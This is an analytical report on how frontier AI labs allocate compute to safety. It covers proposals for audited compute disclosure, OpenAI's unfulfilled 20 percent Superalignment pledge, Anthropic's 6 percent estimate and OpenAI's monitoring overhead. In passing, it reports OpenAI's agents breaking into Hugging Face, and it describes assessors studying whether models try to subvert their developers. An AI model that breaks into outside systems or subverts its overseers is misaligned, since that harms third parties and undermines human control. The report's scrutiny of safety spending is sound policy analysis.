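1. **Logging.** The company keeps a database of all its compute. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the kind of chip, the time and who ran the job. Research jobs also carry their code and datasets, and a pointer to any agents they started. Entries for finished models include whether the output goes into training, and the text itself unless the customer has a contract under which the company keeps no data.
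2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. A mixture of AI and human reviewers then sorts each job into capability or other work, and the company estimates how many chips sat idle.
3. **Publication.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its method, the likely error and any discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside capability research, which it draws at random so that larger projects are more likely to appear.
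4. **Audit.** An independent firm verifies the result.

The pointers matter because agents now start many jobs themselves. Without them, a company could launch a small safety project whose agents went on to run large capability experiments, and the records would not show what had started each experiment.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later moving to financial disclosures or a federal rule. They admit that executives could still lie or staff could hide things from them, but a chief executive who is liable for a number has a strong reason to make sure it's right.

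The proposed Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, could help, though it isn't mainly about compute. According to Hashim in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, it would require larger developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. If a company included its compute shares in that framework, the audit would presumably cover them.

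Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs this kind of accounting, including limits that don't mention compute. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring. A promise to spend a set percentage of compute on safety needs it too, because an auditor who sees only the safety team's chips can count them but can't work out the percentage without knowing how many the rest of the company uses.

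### How large the error would be

Larsen and Dean think their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit an audit's error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure. They don't specify in their summary what the 6 percent is a percentage of, and without that we can't tell whether an audit could verify a safety share.

The 6 percent error probably means 6 percent of all compute, since the disclosure reports everything as a share of that total and the audit exists to catch hidden capability research. In the example lab, the error would then be one and a half times the 4 percent of compute that goes to other research. If it means 6 percent of the reported capability figure, the error is 3.8 points of the lab's compute, still almost as much as other research gets. The safety share would be reliable only if every category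 were accurate to within 6 percent of its own size, which would put other research between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent. That would be hard to guarantee, because a few mislabelled projects could make up a large part of such a small category.

(The resemblance between the 6 percent error and the example lab's 6 percent safety share of research compute is a coincidence, because the shares have different bases.)

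A six-point error matters much less for the slowdown Larsen and Dean want to verify, because they plan to cut capability research by 45 points. But a company that hid six points of capability research above a 15 percent cap would be doing 40 percent more than allowed.

The random sample of projects may be a better check on the safety share than the overall error suggests. If a tenth of the compute outside capability research were mislabelled, a sample of 30 projects would have about a 4 percent chance (0.9^30) of including no mislabelled projects. If 2 percent were mislabelled, that chance would be about 55 percent for one report and 9 percent for four reports, which cover two months. This assumes that readers could spot a capability project from its description. The company writes the descriptions, so an auditor would need to compare at least some of them with the code.

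Sampling also suits mixed-purpose work better than a single yes-or-no rule, because readers who disagree about how much interpretability work counts as safety could each estimate the share from the same 30 projects.

### The outside assessors

In September, Altman matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. Their tasks, as Mowshowitz and the assessors themselves describe them, are:

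| Assessor | What it will examine | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Not stated |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and probably its monitoring | Not stated |
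| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

None of these tasks covers how OpenAI divides its compute. An assessor who finds the alignment tests thin could report that, but couldn't say whether OpenAI had given them too little compute. The pilots therefore can't show what share of its compute OpenAI gives to safety, even when that share is counted company-wide, as OpenAI has interpreted its 2023 pledge.

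The access is also narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. They can't publish results about internal models, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. Transluce takes no payment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge.

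Apollo Research's terms would make a complaint about resources hard to publish even if compute were in scope. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo Research that safety researchers couldn't get chips, Apollo Research could publish that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo Research's team established it independently. Apollo Research is allowed to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

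These terms are still better than the older ones. Under the sample contracts OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed its approval to publish anything. Under the new pilot, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information but not merely unfavorable findings, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Earlier outside reviews, including METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic, didn't focus on the share of compute used for safety either. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR their strongest internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving.

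When Anthropic published its own compute figures in September, it said it would bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor "key metrics such as the ones in this piece", with access like that of its internal risk assessors. One of the piece's three measurements is how the company allocates compute, so the safety share should be within the evaluators' scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators set out to confirm or refute specific claims by a developer. A claim that safety takes 6 percent of research compute would suit this approach, provided that the evaluators can see the logs and the rules for sorting them.

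It is less certain whether the public would see the evidence. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to protect information that could speed up other developers. A list of research projects and the chips each one uses could count as such information. A rival would learn very little from the safety percentage alone, so Anthropic would have a much weaker excuse for withholding an evaluator's verdict on it.

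## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, but it never settled which work would count, what total the fifth was a share of, or who would check. Ten months later it disbanded the team it had created to lead the work, and people close to that team told reporters that it had received far less than a fifth. OpenAI said it was keeping its promise, and the pledge was worded loosely enough that both accounts could be true.

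### The promise

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, might arrive within the decade and "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Nobody knew how to control such a system, and the company wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years.

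The plan required a lot of chips because the team would build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it at enormous scale on the harder problem of aligning systems smarter than itself. Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he hoped to hand over 99 percent or more of the tasks to the AI. The team had about 20 people at the time, and he doubted it would pass 100 within the four years, because the growth would come from "millions of virtual people".

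OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the announcement. After mentioning the new team, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the text, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on superintelligence alignment, but did not say when in those four years it would provide the compute.

Leike told Filan that "secured" compute meant everything OpenAI could use at that point plus everything it had ordered. He said the company chose 20 percent because it was large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but not so large that people would doubt it could still train frontier models. He thought the pledge was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. He didn't know how much compute the work would need, but he was optimistic that he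 could get more if he found a good way to use it.

Because the pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more chips. A sceptical listener raised roughly this point with Wiblin, who interviewed Leike that summer for 80,000 Hours. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, which it would increase by much more than three times, rather than with spending on capability. Many people missed the limit. The South China Morning Post described the project as taking a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and Wiblin introduced it as getting over 20 percent.

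### What the team received

For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The compute it did get came from the regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter.

One source said that nobody had ever set a clear measure for the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

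OpenAI's researchers can also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that come up between the quarterly reviews. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute blocked its more ambitious ideas.

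The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, and then rehired him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work there. Five sources said the compute problems got worse after this, and sources told Kahn that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

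A shortage that began in July would suggest that OpenAI had never planned to supply the chips, while one that began in November could be a side effect of a power struggle.

Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute. His account is milder than what the anonymous sources told Kahn, and "the past few months" fits the version in which things got worse after the board crisis. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

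In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in a New Yorker article about Altman. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but the passage contains no denial of the 1 to 2 percent figure.

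Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, it supports the source who said the shortage existed from the beginning. It also contradicts Leike's 2023 statement to Filan that realism was the reason for not promising more than 20 percent.

The two reports probably share some sources, so they have fewer than ten independent sources between them. Kahn's sources wanted anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back shares from anyone who criticised it. The sources' accounts are more credible because so many of them talked despite these risks. But few researchers would have seen the company's whole compute budget, so the 1 to 2 percent figure may be an informed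 guess.

### OpenAI's answer

On 22 July 2024 five senators, citing Kahn's article, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked the company to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, to give the actual percentage.

The senators' question was looser than the pledge, since it left out "secured to date" and asked about AI safety in general instead of superintelligence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by the end of the month that the company had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", spread over several years. He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the whole company, not just one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. By answering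 yes, he avoided the question about the actual percentage.

Altman then posted a third version, which NDTV (2024) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. The three versions differ on nearly everything that would decide whether OpenAI has kept the promise:

| Version | What the 20 percent is a share of | Work that counts | Deadline |
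|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | July 2027 |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | AI safety, anywhere in the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts, anywhere in the company | None |

Kwon had a point about the team. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected "many teams to contribute", and Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". Leike imagined that his researchers might develop a method and another team might then use most of the chips to scale it up. Critics who say the whole 20 percent was meant for the Superalignment team overstate OpenAI's promise.

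Kwon's other change is harder to defend. OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and said the new team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, disinformation and bias. In Kwon's version, all of that existing work can count toward the 20 percent. So can some of the training that makes ChatGPT pleasant to use, if OpenAI classes it as safety work. Leike told Filan that other teams had taken over this kind of alignment work and that it involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. How much Kwon's version commits OpenAI to therefore depends on whether training on human feedback is safety work, which is disputed.

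Leike also told Filan that OpenAI's old alignment team had two halves. The work of the half that focused on current models went to those other teams, and the half that worked on problems future systems would pose became Superalignment. This suggests that hardly anyone outside Superalignment was working on superintelligence alignment in the team's first year, so its 1 to 2 percent is probably close to all the compute OpenAI used for the purpose it had announced.

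The different versions of the pledge may also explain why Murati called it unrealistic while Kwon said the company was keeping it. She may have meant a fifth of the chips for Leike's work, and he may have meant a fifth of the 2023 chips, to be used eventually for anything OpenAI calls safety.

### How much compute it was

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1,743,000 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,600, or 1.2 percent of the capacity at the end of 2025 (0.9 to 1.6 percent given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate). If the pledge meant only 5 percent a year, OpenAI owed 5,150 H100-equivalents at any one time, or 0.3 percent of the 2025 capacity.

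The 2023 estimate may be the wrong base, though. It is for December, and OpenAI probably had fewer chips in July. But Leike counted chips on order, and some of those may have arrived in 2024 or later. The table shows how much the answer depends on the base. The middle row generously assumes that by July 2023 OpenAI had already ordered everything it was using at the end of 2024. The last row takes Altman's post literally and applies the 20 percent to all the compute the company has.

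| Base for the 20 percent | 20 percent of it (H100-equivalents) | Share of end-2025 capacity | Share if OpenAI owed 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at end of 2023 | 20,600 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Capacity at end of 2024 | 77,200 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Capacity at end of 2025 | 349,000 | 20% | Not applicable |

Capacity is the number of chips available at one moment, but a research team's use is measured in chip time, here in H100-years (one H100 running for one year). If OpenAI set aside 20,600 H100-equivalents for all four years, it would provide 82,400 H100-years. Setting aside 5 percent of its compute each year instead would provide 20,600. If the company's capacity grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end estimates, it had about 1.1 million H100-years over 2024 and 2025 combined. Keeping the promise in full during those two years would have taken 3.7 percent of that, and the 5 percent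 version would have taken 0.9 percent.

The pledge's reported dollar value hints at which version people had in mind. On the same assumption, OpenAI's $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 bought roughly 900,000 H100-years at about $17,800 each. At that price, a fifth of the chips for all four years (82,400 H100-years) would cost about $1.5 billion, and 5 percent a year (20,600 H100-years) would cost about $370 million. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which fits the first version much better, though the match is rough because compute was probably more expensive in 2023. Altman's version would have cost $3.2 billion in 2025 alone and would cost $10 billion in 2026.

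The team reportedly received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, less than it would have had under even the lowest steady schedule. At the end of 2023, that share was between 1,030 and 2,060 H100-equivalents, compared with 5,150 at 5 percent a year. Old hardware may make the gap larger. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their rated number of 8-bit operations per second, so an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about a third of an H100. If the team's oldest cluster held A100s and its researchers were counting chips, their share of computing power was below 1 to 2 percent.

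Only one of the schedules that Kahn's source listed fits these figures, the one that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year, which began in July 2026. As of early December 2026, OpenAI has seven months left, and it has grown so much that it could still deliver everything. Even if it had delivered nothing so far, providing 20,600 H100-years in seven months would take about 35,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025. Providing the full 82,400 H100-years would take about 8 percent.

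### Why the chips didn't arrive

A shortage of talent doesn't explain this case well. The team had about 25 researchers and projects waiting for chips, and managers turned down its requests for more. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity would have given each researcher more than 800 H100-equivalents, compared with the 40 to 80 they got from 1 to 2 percent. Under Greenblatt's formula for AI research, ten to twenty times the chips would have let the same people do about three to four times as much research, though he doesn't claim the formula fits safety work.

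A better excuse is that a small allocation in the first year would have been sensible under the plan itself. Leike told Filan that he wanted to know within two years which techniques to use and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three. Running that researcher at scale, which would take the most compute, would come last. His team had tried to use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough. He also said that they still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use the compute wisely.

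But the excuse works only if OpenAI intended to increase the allocation later, and the reports suggest it did not. If OpenAI had been saving the compute for 2026, it could have told Leike so. Instead, according to Farrow and Marantz, Murati told him to stop asking. OpenAI then disbanded the team before reaching the part of the plan that needed the most compute.

Competition is a more plausible explanation. At the end of 2023, the full pledge would have taken a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, while ChatGPT had a huge number of users to serve and rivals were training models to catch up with GPT-4. It's easy to see why managers found the number unrealistic once they had to take the chips from somebody. But 5 percent a year would have been much easier, and they apparently didn't provide that either. Competition also becomes a weaker explanation every year, because the same quantity of compute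 is a shrinking share of what OpenAI has.

The pledge is weak evidence of what Altman and his colleagues believed about the danger. Leike told Wiblin that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the commitment, which seems to suggest that its leaders took the danger seriously. But OpenAI could make the promise without giving up any chips right away, and it benefited immediately. Leike later called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", since researchers who worried about superintelligence had a reason to stay. The refusals are better evidence of what the leaders believed. At the least, safety research on future systems usually lost when it competed with other uses for chips in 2023 and 2024.

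The company was shifting its priorities towards current systems. When Leike left, Altman and Brockman responded with a post stressing rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI planned to focus much more on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 fit that reading. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This probably cost far more than 5,150 chips would have. OpenAI's leaders seem much more willing to pay for safety when an existing model has caused trouble than when the danger comes from a model that doesn't exist yet. Superalignment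 worked entirely on the danger from future models, which is also what the highest stated odds of catastrophe are mostly about.

### A promise nobody could check

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any figure for how much of the pledge it has delivered. Secrecy is a weak excuse, because the company has already disclosed how much its data-centre capacity has grown, and rivals could make little use of the number of chip-hours spent on superintelligence alignment. If OpenAI had met its commitment, publishing the number would be an easy way to end the argument, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't, at least as people understood the pledge in 2023.

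The only similar later figure is from August 2026, when OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the models use to produce the monitored output. This is extra compute for certain workloads, not a share of the company's total. But the estimate does show how little Kwon's version of the pledge might require. If monitoring counts as safety, and OpenAI monitors workloads using 103,000 H100-equivalents, about 6 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025, the monitoring takes 20,600 H100-equivalents. OpenAI could then keep the promise without funding any research on superintelligence.

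In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", a fixed quantity that would be worth about 1 percent of its compute two years later. The loose wording helped the company from the start, because journalists and senators took the pledge to mean a fifth of all its compute. In August 2024 Altman repeated that larger version, and VentureBeat reported that the company remained committed to giving at least 20 percent of its compute to safety research. If anyone tried to hold OpenAI to that, it could cite the 2023 wording. The announcement also gives critics nothing to enforce before July 2027, because OpenAI set no minimum for any earlier year.

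OpenAI could have avoided most of this by adding one sentence to its 2023 pledge. It could have promised, for example, at least 5,000 H100s' worth of compute every quarter until July 2027 for research on controlling systems smarter than people, with the total published each year. People could still have argued about which projects counted. But Leike's team could have pointed to the promise when managers refused their requests, and the senators could have asked for a number that OpenAI had already agreed to publish.

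## How much compute and money goes to safety now

On 17 September 2026, days after Amodei called for slowing AI development, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. OpenAI never gave a comparable figure for its pledge.

The estimate was one of three measurements. The other two cover how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also explained its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements. The company said compute is worth tracking because how a developer divides its chips shows where it is concentrating its efforts, and because "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

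### What the 6 percent includes

Anthropic calls its figure conservative because it counted work that improves both safety and capability as capability research, and because it left out safeguard classifiers. The first choice is close to the rule Larsen and Dean propose, and it probably excludes most training on human feedback from the safety total.

The second rule could matter as much as everything the 6 percent includes. In Larsen and Dean's example lab, safeguard classifiers use 4 units of compute for every 19 that serve customers. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that 27 percent includes the classifiers, and the example's ratio holds at Anthropic, the classifiers take up to 4.7 percent of its compute spending, about as much as safety research does. But Larsen and Dean made up the ratio for their example, and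 a lab with more efficient classifiers would spend much less on them.

Leaving the classifiers out still seems right when comparing safety spending with the stated odds of catastrophe. The highest odds are mainly about AI escaping human control, which classifiers do little to prevent. Someone more worried about engineered pandemics would want to include the classifiers.

Anthropic also warned that one week can't show a trend. The safety share of research compute can change even when the safety teams' own compute doesn't. Suppose they use 6 of the 100 units of compute in research, and the company moves 20 units from serving customers to a training run. The safety share falls from 6 to 5 percent. A week in which a large training run ends could raise the share, so a single number can't show whether the week of 13 July was typical.

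The company also warns that compute measures cost, not effort. This is in slight tension with its first reason for tracking compute, that it shows where developers concentrate their efforts. Both can be true if readers compare the same kind of work over time. For example, a fall in the safety share from 6 to 3 percent over a year would be some evidence about a developer's priorities.

### The disputed 12 percent

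Press accounts of the disclosure also give a figure of 12 percent but disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety work took about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-led research, while EconoTimes reports that AI-led research of every kind took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute.

The difference matters for the claim that AI agents can relieve the shortage of safety researchers. If IT之家 is right, safety work is twice as likely as the average research job to be led by AI, which is good evidence that the safety teams already rely heavily on agents. If EconoTimes is right, AI could have led all of the safety work or none of it, so the figure doesn't show how much the safety teams use agents.

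It's also possible that Anthropic reported two separate figures that were both 12 percent. In that case, AI-led safety work took about 1.4 percent of research compute (12 percent of 12 percent), or roughly a quarter of the safety total. The accounts give the same 6 percent figure, and neither version of the 12 percent is safety's share of all research compute, so it is wrong to say that Anthropic spends 12 percent of its research compute on safety.

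### Converting the share to dollars

Anthropic's disclosure doesn't establish the cost of research compute, which is needed to convert safety's 6 percent share into dollars. The best starting point is Gan's calculation, from Anthropic's registration statement, that at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If the same split held, about $7.3 billion went to those other uses, and safety's 6 percent share would be about $0.44 billion, or 4.4 percent of all compute spending.

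The true research share may be lower, because the 73 percent also covers free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, or higher, because it is a minimum. Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to research in 2025. The table applies the 6 percent to several possible research shares, with total spending at $10 billion a quarter:

| Research as a share of compute spending | Safety compute per quarter | Per year | Safety share of all compute spending |
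|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.30 billion | $1.2 billion | 3.0% |
| 60% | $0.36 billion | $1.4 billion | 3.6% |
| 73% | $0.44 billion | $1.8 billion | 4.4% |
| 80% | $0.48 billion | $1.9 billion | 4.8% |

Anthropic probably spends between $1 billion and $2 billion a year on compute for work that it counts purely as safety, or 3 to 5 percent of its compute bill. This estimate assumes that the safety teams' chips cost as much as other teams' chips. If the safety teams use older hardware, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did, the dollar figure is too high. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

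At the 73 percent split, Anthropic spends as much on safety compute in one quarter as it spent on all its compute in 2023 ($433 million). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1,190,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If safety's share of chips matches its 4.4 percent share of spending, Anthropic's safety teams may now use about 52,000 of them. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to safety, which is 20,600 H100-equivalents based on its estimated capacity at the end of that year. Anthropic's figure is two and a half times as large, but the comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because its figure covers all safety research and OpenAI's pledge covered only work on controlling superintelligence.

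At the company's value after its first day of trading, shareholders would break even on spending $1.8 billion a year if it lowered the odds of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points a year. Americans as a whole would break even with a reduction of about five in ten million, valuing each life at $10 million.

Safety's share of total compute can also change because of changes elsewhere in the business. According to Gan, the maximum share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to paying customers fell from 38 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in the first half of 2026. If safety had stayed at 6 percent of the rest, its share of the total would have risen from 3.7 to 4.4 percent, with no change in how Anthropic ranked safety against capability research. Its share of research compute would not have changed. Research compute is therefore the better base for judging a lab's priorities, while total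 compute is better for judging how much it gives up for safety.

### What the prospectus adds

Audited accounts would be stronger evidence than a company's own estimate for one week. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, contains accounts. But American accounting rules only require a company to report its total research and development cost, not a separate figure for safety. Gan notes that spending that doesn't go to serving paying customers includes some safety work, but doesn't say how much. The 5 percent safety share in Gan's model is an assumption, though it is close to the 4.4 percent estimate.

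The filing is more useful for judging whether Anthropic could give safety more chips. Gan quotes the company as describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If that's accurate, Anthropic can't easily argue that chips doing other work couldn't be moved to safety, though it does warn investors that its infrastructure may end up poorly suited to its needs if they change. The company also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. The price of the chips therefore understates what safety research costs Anthropic, since customers would presumably have paid more to use them.

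*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), based on a reading of the whole filing, includes four financial points among its takeaways, none of them about the cost of safety. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, its operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, its growth had slowed in the third quarter, and it had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute.

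The cash on hand would pay for more than 70 years of safety compute at the current $1.8 billion a year, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why the safety share isn't higher. The $800 billion in commitments is a better guide to future spending. If 4.4 percent of it went to safety, that would be about $35 billion over the life of the contracts. A lab could raise the safety share without taking chips from existing projects by assigning a larger share of new chips to safety as they arrive.

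Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and mostly treats the difficulty of making AI do what people intend as an ordinary engineering problem. This is odd in a prospectus, where companies usually list every risk they can think of because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Anthropic may have wanted to sound like a normal company to people buying shares, or its leaders' public warnings may overstate what they believe.

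According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also made clear that it would not slow down by itself, apart from letting in outside evaluators. Within weeks the company went further than its prospectus had suggested, when Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining in November. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That plan gives the company a strong commercial reason to put each new chip into capability research, so safety work has to compete with that research for compute.

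### OpenAI's monitoring bill

OpenAI's nearest equivalent figure is an overhead, not a share. On 18 August 2026, the company announced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this.

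How much of OpenAI's total this comes to depends on how much work the system covers, and the 20 percent figure doesn't settle that. If monitored work takes a share w of all the company's compute, the monitoring takes 0.2 × w. The table assumes OpenAI's compute bill is $50 billion a year, which is what Brockman testified it would be in 2026:

| Monitored work as a share of all compute | Monitoring as a share of all compute | Cost per year |
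|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | 2% | $1 billion |
| 30% | 6% | $3 billion |
| 83% (all other work) | 17% | $8.3 billion |

Even if OpenAI monitored everything it did, the monitoring system would use a sixth of its compute rather than a fifth. Monitoring only a tenth of its work would still cost about $1 billion a year, more than half of what Anthropic seems to spend on safety compute.

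However, a safety total that included that billion would not be comparable to Anthropic's. Anthropic's 6 percent covers research, which may help make later models safer. OpenAI's monitoring protects against models while they run, and the company has to keep paying for it as long as they do. A lab could spend heavily on either one and nothing on the other. Anthropic's figure also excludes safeguard classifiers, which are probably the closest thing it has to monitoring of customer work.

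The 20 percent is also unrelated to the 20 percent in the 2023 pledge, which was a fixed quantity of chips for research on controlling superintelligence. Confusing the two favors OpenAI, because a reader who hears that the company "spends 20 percent on safety monitoring" could easily think it has kept its promise.

The same announcement covered the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a safety measure that wouldn't show up in the share of compute spent on safety. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses. Constantin attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to tests of an unreleased model, Astra, on 7 August. After the tests, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

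During the pause, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, so many of the chips presumably stayed in use. Some of that work would appear in a compute log as safety testing and some as ordinary training. OpenAI's main loss was time on its best models, which doesn't appear in any budget. Anthropic also lost time through its six-week delay. A safety total that counts only chips and dollars therefore understates what both companies have given up, although Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down.

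### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Comparing the other three labs with Anthropic would require each lab's total research compute, the share that goes to safety, and the rules used to count that share. Even the totals are hard to establish, because Google and Meta publish accounts for whole corporations, whose research budgets also pay for search, advertising and consumer devices. Epoch AI's estimates of the labs' own chips have wide uncertainty intervals for the same reason.

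Suppose that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each put half of their compute into research at the end of 2025, based on OpenAI's split that year, and gave safety 6 percent of that half, a figure taken from Anthropic. Safety would then have between 30,000 and 76,000 H100-equivalents at Google DeepMind, between 18,000 and 49,000 at Meta, and between 17,000 and 21,000 at xAI. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta overlap so much that, even if both companies reported the same percentage, we couldn't tell which gave its safety researchers more compute. Only xAI's total compute is known precisely enough to convert a percentage into a useful estimate of chips.

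Larsen and Dean want labs to publish the chip-conversion ratios behind their figures along with the shares. The ratios would help readers compare different kinds of chips, but they wouldn't show which chips at Google and Meta belong to the AI labs. Those companies would have to disclose that too, and a company that moves chips between its lab and its other businesses may not have a fixed answer.

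### Grants to outside researchers

The labs also fund some outside safety research, but the programmes they announced in 2023 were tiny compared with their compute bills. That October the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, part of which came from philanthropists. In December OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Anthropic's safety teams now use about $10 million of compute every two days.

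The labs were much smaller when they made these grants, so the grants are a poor guide to what they give in 2026. Still, OpenAI's grant programme was worth less than 1 percent of the roughly $1.5 billion that its 20 percent pledge would have cost over four years.

The largest potential source of safety money is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to what it called "AI resilience", without saying at the time how much would go to each. Resilience can also mean helping society withstand effects of AI such as cyberattacks, so even the AI share may pay for little research on keeping models under control. If a tenth of the $25 billion went to that research, it would be worth about 17 months of Anthropic's safety compute.

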